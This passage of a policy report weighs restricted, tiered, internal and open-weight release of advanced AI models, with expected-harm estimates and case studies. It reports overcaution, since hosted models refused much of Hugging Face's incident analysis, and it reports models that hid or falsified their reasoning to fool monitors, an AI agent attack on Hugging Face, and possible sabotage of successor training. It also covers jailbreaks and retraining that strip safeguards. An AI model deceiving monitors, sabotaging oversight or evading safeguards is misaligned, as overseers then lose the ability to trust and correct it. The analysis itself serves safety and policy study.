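Under the earlier limit of 0.25 expected events, the developer could offer restricted access but not a public release, even with the quick repair. For a public release to meet the limit, the developer would have to close the bypass within about 6% of the period, or 20 days if the period is a year. Anthropic took nearly that long to bring Fable 5 back in June, and kept the model switched off in the meantime.

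### Adding the benefits

A risk limit leaves out what people gain from the model. To compare harms and benefits on the same scale, suppose that model B also helps defenders repair software before anyone attacks it. Without filters, public access would prevent one harmful event over the period. The filters block a quarter of this useful work, so public access with filters would prevent 0.75 events. Restricted access avoids this over-blocking, but the selected partners look after only some of the software that attackers target, so it would prevent 0.5 events.

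| Release | Events caused | Events prevented | Net events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Public, quick repair | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Public, no repair | 1.09 | 0.75 | −0.34 |

If the developer can repair a bypass quickly, public release is now slightly better than restricted access, although it exceeds the risk limit. A company that weighs risks against benefits, as Anthropic now does, would release the model, while one with a fixed risk limit, as Anthropic used to have, would restrict it.

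The advantage is small, and modest changes could reverse it. Public release is better than restricted access only if the chance of a universal bypass is below about 8% with quick repair, or below 1% without repair. Restricted access would also be the better choice if the selected partners could prevent 0.6 events instead of 0.5.

Over-blocking matters about as much. If the filters blocked 40% of the useful work instead of 25%, public release would prevent 0.6 events, and restricted access would again be better. If the developer accepted this extra over-blocking to halve b to 0.005, the stricter filters would avoid about 0.1 harmful events but fail to prevent 0.15 others, so they would do more harm than good. They would also do little about the universal bypass, which is the larger danger.

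Restricted access depends on vetting. If criminals stole one partner's login and shared it with 100 others, the expected number of events would be 110 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1.1, about as bad as a public release with a bypass that nobody repairs. The selected users may also be more skilled than the public, which would raise u for any who turned out to be malicious.

Most of a general-purpose model's value comes from uses other than preventing attacks, so the release decision also depends on how severe a harmful event would be. Public release with quick repair causes 0.19 more events than restricted access. If an event costs $10 million, the expected loss is $1.9 million, which a popular model could easily repay in ordinary programming and office work. If an event costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $1.9 billion, and the case for restricting access is far stronger.

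A developer can also start with restricted access and widen it later. If the first users repair enough software to halve u, the public release with quick repair would cause about 0.14 expected events, well within the limit.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic took this staged approach with its Mythos models. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a few large technology companies through Project Glasswing instead of selling it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, meaning that defenders get a capability before everyone else. Anthropic backed the project with up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards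 in the month before that launch.

Withholding Mythos Preview made sense only if it was much better at hacking than the models already on sale. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence in June and assessed the skill of exploiting known flaws separately from that of finding new ones.

The evidence on exploits is strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen little difference between the two models were often looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

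The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search for flaws, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from the new model and how much from the extra money. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

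The partners' reports are mostly enthusiastic. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported doing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, though it credited leading models in general, including OpenAI's. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, were much less impressed. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This was an unusually hard test, because curl had already received far more scrutiny than most software, including heavy auditing and searches by several AI scanners.

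Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered. Both save time for a team with thousands of possible flaws to check. Still, the evidence that the model would help attackers write exploits is better than the evidence that defenders needed this model to find flaws. Older models with the same budget might have provided some of Glasswing's benefit.

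It is also uncertain how dangerous a public release would have been. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But as the journalist Tom Quinn reported, the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Epoch AI thought that if these capabilities became widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That supports giving defenders a head start more than it supports withholding the model indefinitely, because repairs that take a few months only justify a temporary restriction.

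### Tiers of access at OpenAI

Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reports that while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a select few companies, OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber, its security model at the time, to thousands of developers. OpenAI vetted them through Trusted Access for Cyber, which its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as based on identity and trust.

OpenAI divided users of the next version into three tiers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*. The public gets GPT-5.5 with the standard restrictions. Verified defenders get the same model with looser filters, so they can, for example, reproduce a known flaw to repair it. GPT-5.5-Cyber has the fewest restrictions and is for authorised penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. At launch, only vetted defenders of critical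 infrastructure could get it.

In the formula's terms, each step up in access lets more requests through and reduces the number of people who might abuse them. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive about security requests and paired it with stricter verification and monitoring. Verified users still face safeguards against requests that could support real-world harm. To guard against stolen logins, individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security, while organisations can instead attest that their login systems resist phishing.

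Vetting thousands of people makes the quality of the checks more important. Suppose 5,000 people pass and 1% of them are malicious. With b at 0.5 and u at 0.02, the expected number of events is 0.5, five times the total for the restricted release in the worked example. If only 0.1% are malicious, the expected number falls to 0.05. OpenAI's approach reaches many defenders that Anthropic's left out, including people who protect smaller organisations, and it can be just as safe if the verification is good. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many malicious applicants get through, which is much harder to measure than a filter's error rate because a successful impostor looks like an honest user.

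### The "covered frontier model"

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a category for models that might need special handling. It directed officials to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.

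A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are very different from the large companies that received Mythos Preview first.

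This threshold is only for hacking capability, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but average at hacking would not qualify. Safeguards are not part of the definition either. NIST (2026) notes that developers often give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would therefore presumably both be covered.

The order does not set a standard of protection that a covered model must meet before release. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the order rules out mandatory licensing while building what a workable licensing system would need, a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The benchmark would help, but a regulator would also need to test safeguards, or it would have to treat every capable model alike. The June export controls on Fable 5 were a response to a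 failure of safeguards, yet the order's definition does not mention safeguards. Anthropic later promised to give officials early access to both its models and its safeguards for testing.

A developer can't easily prepare for rules it hasn't seen. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the government would not publish which models the framework includes, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and the questions might themselves help attackers. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners. A security company that hears nothing can't tell whether it failed a check or was never considered.

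### Keeping a model inside the company

The most restrictive choice is to keep a model inside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this for their future leading models. More than two dozen sources told her about the debates and said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

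The sources said that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If so, this undermines safeguards arguments that depend on reading a model's reasoning. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how common the behaviour is. But the number of sources makes the report somewhat more credible, and the summer's incidents had already shown that Mythos 5's written reasoning could mislead a monitor.

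Keeping a model internal greatly reduces deliberate misuse, because outsiders can't send it requests. It does much less to prevent harm the model causes by itself. Suppose a company's employees give a model 100,000 tasks, and in one of every 10,000 it starts something harmful that no control stops. If each of those ten cases has a 2% chance of causing a harmful event, the expected number of harmful events is 0.2, the same as for a public release of model B without a universal bypass. Employees may also give the model more access than any customer would. A model can harm outsiders before any of them has used it, and Mills points out that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

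An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and neither company's reply specifies a level of risk at which the company would have to stop.

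The developers' policies do apply to internal use, with different triggers. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical capability during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google's safety case reviews also cover large internal rollouts once a model reaches certain capability levels (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks of sabotage or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. A model working without supervision could do a lot in that time, and the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has made that determination.

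Anthropic's policy also explains why sabotage may be a greater concern inside an AI company than outside. A model that staff use throughout their research could influence how they train its successors and tamper with the evidence they use to judge how safe those successors are. Employees are a risk too, so for models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends controls strong enough to stop any malicious insider, even the chief executive, from causing a catastrophe.

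Some people see a compromise in which companies keep the most capable models and sell products based on them in fields such as science and business. Outsiders would get some of the benefits without being able to ask the model for whatever they liked. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to prove a theorem, other mathematicians could use the result without access to the model. The company would still have to control the model while it did the work.

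## Open-weight models, whose safeguards can be removed

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the controls that a safeguards argument relies on. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

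Publishing a model's weights therefore pushes b towards 1. Model B would then be expected to cause 20 harmful events, compared with 0.2 as a hosted model, although its capability is the same. Attackers' lack of skill at removing safeguards offers little protection because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can remove them and republish the model for everyone else.

With b fixed near 1, the decision to publish depends almost entirely on capability. To stay under the earlier limit of 0.25 events, model B could have a u of up to 0.025 if hosted, but only 0.00025 if published. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Some of them work at Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models.

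A developer also can't correct a mistake in an open-weight model after publishing it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

### Capability that appears later

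Because published weights stay available, the developer has to consider what capabilities people may eventually get from them. Z.ai's models show how much these can differ from a model's score at release. The company released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that both use the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage in which a developer refines a model already trained on a huge body of text.

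According to Z.ai's figures, reported in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone who had judged the underlying model by its June score would have greatly underestimated how capable it could become.

Few outsiders have Z.ai's data, skills and computing power, so most could not have achieved this with the published GLM-5.2. But training methods spread and computing gets cheaper, while the published weights stay the same. The concern fades only once a better model is freely available, because the old one then adds little to what attackers already have.

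### Training a model for misuse before release

A refusal test examines a model as released, so it is a poor guide to what an attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss-120b extensively but not build such a model from scratch.

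OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. It then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. It kept both versions private and compared them with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its High capability threshold. It also compared the biology version with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

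The retrained biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

The hacking version barely improved. It scored below o3, and none of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which extra hacking practice did little to fix. Better software around the model might reduce those weaknesses later.

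The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in the biology tests, but often by a small margin. On most of these tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing gpt-oss might slightly increase biological risk.

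The comparison has weaknesses that bias it in opposite directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models for misuse, so it underestimated what attackers could already get from them and probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. But it used fairly little training data and simple software tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. OpenAI also did not try adding back the dangerous biology documents it had left out of the original training.

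METR (2025) reviewed the methods before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders could therefore see that the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, but they could not tell how close either model was to the threshold.

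METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its report, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI limited the review to methods, so METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review also did not cover an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model for its own work and publishes the result.

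Tse and colleagues now call this kind of worst-case testing a necessary step before an open-weight release.

### Removing the capability itself

A developer that can't keep b low after publication can try to lower u instead, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Such filtering makes a model less dangerous, whereas the filters on a hosted model such as Fable 5 make it safer. For a published model B to cause no more harm than the hosted version, its u would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.0002.

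O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). One model learned from all the data, and others learned from data filtered to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a small AI classifier to recheck flagged documents in the final training stage, so that more harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

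The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, the models substantially resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times what existing post-training defences could withstand.

This result is impressive for the field, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a million dollars to spend, could do far more. The tests also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon.

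Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge at the time of use. They wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might, and the filtered models did well. A second defence, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous topics, made the passages harder for them to use. But no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

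O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can find the information by searching, the model may add little. This argument is reasonable when the answer is in one passage, as it was in their test. It is less reassuring when a more capable model can combine scattered findings into a plan, which the attacker might not have been able to do alone.

Partial filtering of training data may achieve little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose biology data the company had not cut this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

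It is still unclear whether data filtering can work for hacking. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and many customers want a model that understands software well. Removing everything useful for an attack could ruin the model as a programming assistant. Data filtering is therefore more promising for biology than for the hacking abilities that caused most of the disputes in 2026.

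Some developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. It adds that nobody had yet tested how well this safeguard survives retraining in such models.

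Newer methods improve on removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of much bigger ones.

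In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the test subject. They filtered the data and actively suppressed medical knowledge during training. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. These results still need testing at full scale, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

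In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried existing methods for removing capabilities after training. They tested a range of small models, and no method removed a capability durably while leaving related skills intact. They concluded that removal after training cannot by itself support a safety case for open weights. Developers would find such removal more convenient than filtering the training data, because they could wait until tests had revealed a capability. Filtering gives stronger protection, but a developer has to choose what to filter before training, when it can only guess how dangerous the model will be. If it guesses wrong, it may have to retrain the model from scratch.

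### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models tend to match the abilities of today's best closed models after a delay, which gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay for hacking. For each open model, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. The best open model, GLM-5.2, trailed by four months on short tasks and nearly seven on long attacks. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a delay of six to ten months.

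The four-month figure is the more reliable of the two, because AISI has far more short tasks than long attacks. With five attempts at each short task, GLM-5.2 matched its closed counterpart, Claude Opus 4.6, at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI also found that the two models had similar hacking ability.

How much the gap has narrowed is less certain. AISI has published results for only two open models and gave few details of the 2025 tests. The lag might also differ in biology, which AISI did not test. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

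Later estimates differ on whether open-weight models have matched Mythos Preview. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models had arrived. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI's hacking index puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

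How far open-weight models lag may depend on the skill measured. In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Fable 5 at finding software flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, was released for download in November, about five months after Mythos 5's launch. Defenders should probably plan for a lag of around six months or less.

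### Hosting first, publishing later

Defenders benefit from the lag only if they get the closed model early and use the time well. Fasano and colleagues say that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The partners had less than five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a patch and users have to install it.

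An open-weight developer can give defenders extra time by hosting its model before releasing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which security partners tested under controlled conditions before the company offered wider access and, last, released the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Moonshot had delayed Kimi K3's weights for eleven days. Such short delays may be long enough to find serious mistakes, but they give companies little time to repair their software.

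A hosted trial is most useful when the developer is unsure what its model can do. Suppose tests give u = 0.0001, so that publishing the model would cause 0.1 expected events, but there is a 5% chance that u is really 0.02. Publishing immediately gives 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1.1 expected events. If a hosted trial would reveal such an underestimate four times in five, and the developer then kept the model hosted, the total would fall to about 0.3, not counting any harm during the trial.

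A trial helps much less if the developer already knows that the model is dangerous. Even if defenders repaired enough software during the trial to halve model B's u, publishing it would still cause 10 expected events, fifty times as many as the original hosted version. Tse and colleagues recommend restricted access, or hosting without publication, for models whose risk is tolerable only with controls.

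Strengthening a model's refusals during the delay can't solve this problem either. After GLM-5.3's release, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is a fair criticism of Z.ai's safeguards as released, but even excellent refusal training would have done little to stop someone prepared to retrain the model.

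### Hardware and licences

A model can be too large for some attackers to run, which lowers N. An Nvidia H200, a processor common in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least twelve of them just to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk from the largest open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers.

If only 50 of model B's 1,000 attackers could run it, publication would cause 50 × 1 × 0.02 = 1 expected event instead of 20, which is still five times the hosted figure. The attackers with the best equipment may also be the most skilled. If their u were 0.1 instead of 0.02, they would cause 5 expected events.

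The barrier is lower than the price of the hardware suggests, because both access to a model and the computing power to run it can be rented. According to Willison, most of the companies that offered K3 on release day charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. These companies can monitor their customers, which restores some control. But an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring can rent computing power and run a private copy. Smaller models need less computing power. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for GLM-5.3, about a seventh of the size of K3.

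Moonshot's licence for K3 mainly affects other businesses. The licence for its earlier K2 model required only that the largest commercial users display the model's name. K3's licence goes further by requiring hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

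The agreements give Moonshot some influence over the big hosting companies, which it could use to require monitoring or filters. But the clause applies only to companies selling access, so it doesn't cover someone who runs K3 privately to break into a company's network.

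## The ethics of open and restricted release

Developers can use tests to make a rough estimate of the harm that might follow from publishing a model's weights, but tests don't settle how to weigh that harm against what people would gain. The question of how to weigh them became a public dispute in July 2026, after Kimi K3 led some American officials to consider banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

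### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter against such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The signatories argue that open weights make AI available to more people, strengthen competition, give customers control over their own data and models, and help defenders and outside researchers. They admit that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but think leaving advanced AI to a few closed providers is riskier. Google and OpenAI signed within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

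Anthropic did not sign. In Anthropic's reply, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. He said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

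The two sides therefore agreed about weak models and the ban, but disagreed about what to assume of very capable models. The signatories think wide access helps defenders and makes safeguards easier to develop. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants to use tests to decide.

Both sides also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president said in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) that Chinese models could push prices down. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and that cheap open models could reduce their profit margins. Two of Amodei's three proposals would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Masnick pointed out in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that the company had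 never released an open-weight model.

Moonshot had commercial reasons for publishing K3. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped taking new subscribers because it ran out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone.

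These incentives can distort decisions in either direction. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, Commey (2026) observes that a company earning money from restricted access may restrict more than is good for society, while one that gains users by publishing may publish too much if the harm from misuse falls on others. These incentives are a good reason to check each side's factual claims, but they don't make any of the arguments wrong. Amodei deserves some credit for opposing a ban that would have protected his company from competition.

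### Shared benefits and independence from suppliers

The broadest argument for open release is that it gives many people something useful:

1. Anyone with enough computing power can use and adapt a published model without the developer's permission.
2. Users don't depend on a supplier that may raise its prices, change the model or withdraw it.
3. These benefits are large and widely shared.
4. So a developer should publish its model unless that would do more harm than good.

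Fable 5's customers discovered what the second premise was worth on 12 June, when their model disappeared overnight.

The first premise is weakest for the largest models. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running K3, which rules out a school or a small hospital. Most users will still depend on a hosting company, but they can switch companies and keep the same model because several offer it. Smaller models, such as the version of OpenAI's gpt-oss that needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, can make people fully independent of suppliers.

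But running a model privately doesn't remove its developer's influence. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, such as denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, even when run on American machines. Users can retrain the model to correct this, which is impossible with most hosted models, but they have to notice the problem first.

Amodei accepts most of this argument for models without dangerous capabilities. For dangerous models, the argument depends on the fourth premise, and the size of the benefit has to be compared with that of the harm.

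### Outside inspection

Developers miss faults in their models and have reasons to keep quiet about some of those they find. Outsiders who can examine the weights should find more of these faults and help correct them. The letter's signatories compare this with open-source software, where many programmers can check the same code.

The comparison with open-source software is only partly apt. A programmer can read source code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights in the same way. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that an open-weight model's training data and history may also remain unknown. Faults are also harder to correct, because most people who use a popular program eventually install its fixes, while an attacker can keep a faulty model for the sake of the fault.

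Outsiders can also find many faults without access to a model's weights. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Researchers can run that kind of test on a hosted model.

Some research requires a model's weights, such as testing how easily someone could retrain the model for misuse. A developer could share the weights only with selected researchers, but it would then choose its own critics and could demand approval over their reports, as OpenAI did with METR. If anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot refuse a critic access. Private arrangements would need strong guarantees of independence to give researchers the same freedom.

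### Defenders and the attack on Hugging Face

Open weights may also help people defend themselves:

1. Attackers use capable AI.
2. Defenders need comparable AI to keep up.
3. Hosted models sometimes refuse defensive work because their filters mistake it for an attack.
4. Defenders can run an open-weight model without those filters.
5. So publishing capable models helps defenders.

The best-known example comes from Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyse it with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. They then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them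 do in hours what would usually take days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in it never left the company.

Hugging Face didn't yet know that its attackers were OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's later technical report confirms. The models that refused to help were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face named them in its fuller timeline of 27 July, cited by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. It said that they "refused a large part of that work", so they apparently did some of it. Nobody has reported whether the stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June dispute caused the refusals.

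The popular story is therefore accurate in its main points, and it supports the third and fourth premises. Hugging Face's business depends on open models and it signed the letter, so it had an interest in telling the story. But it published the first account eight days before the letter, and said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

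This shows that a defender needed an unfiltered model, but not that everyone should have one. Commey suggests two alternatives. Operators of critical systems could keep a vetted private copy of a model, whether or not the model itself is public, or providers could offer an emergency mode that relaxes the filters for identified responders and logs what they do. Commey also notes that nobody ran the refusing models and GLM-5.2 on the same material under matched conditions, so GLM-5.2's own contribution to the investigation is unknown.

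Both alternatives carry risks. An attacker could use a stolen login to enter the emergency mode, and private copies can leak. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Meta first gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and that the weights were on the public internet a week later. A developer should share private copies only of models whose publication it could tolerate, or else keep the copies on machines it helps to secure.

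The attack is evidence that keeping a model's weights private does not by itself keep other people safe, since the attacking models were OpenAI's own and one was an internal prototype. For the same reason, it hardly tests Amodei's argument that open-weight models are hard to control, though Axios called it a live test of that argument.

Open weights may help attackers more than defenders, and the balance probably differs between fields. A company can often fix a software flaw within days or weeks, although its customers may take longer to install the fix. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, the argument that open weights help defenders supports publishing some models that can hack, but gives almost no support to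 publishing models that could help make such a virus.

### Power in a few hands

If a few companies or governments control the most capable AI, they can decide who uses it, watch what people do with it, and cut off anyone they dislike. Even if the people who hold this power today mean well, their successors may not. A published model limits that power because nobody can take it back. Supporters of open release conclude that society should accept some misuse in return for this protection.

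The US government's interventions over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June are examples of this worry. The government may have had good reasons in either case, but the people affected had no say.

Amodei also fears concentrated power but draws a different conclusion. He worries mainly that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for conquest or repression. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police, so it makes no difference whether other models are open. Powerful organisations can also download whatever anyone publishes, and they have more computing power to run it, so publication doesn't reliably narrow the gap between them and weaker ones.

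A model can protect people's independence without making them as powerful as a government. A newspaper that runs a second-rate model on its own machines is harder to silence than one whose only model belongs to a company the government can pressure. This argument is convincing for everyday work such as research and translation, but much less so for military power, where second-rate models may be no defence at all.

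Power over open models is also concentrated. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese. Xi Jinping encouraged openness in a speech that July, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concludes that China has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Users can keep the models they have already downloaded, but their supply of new ones depends partly on the Chinese government.

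### Harm that cannot be undone

The permanence that protects users from a supplier also prevents a developer from correcting a mistake. That gives the main argument for restriction:

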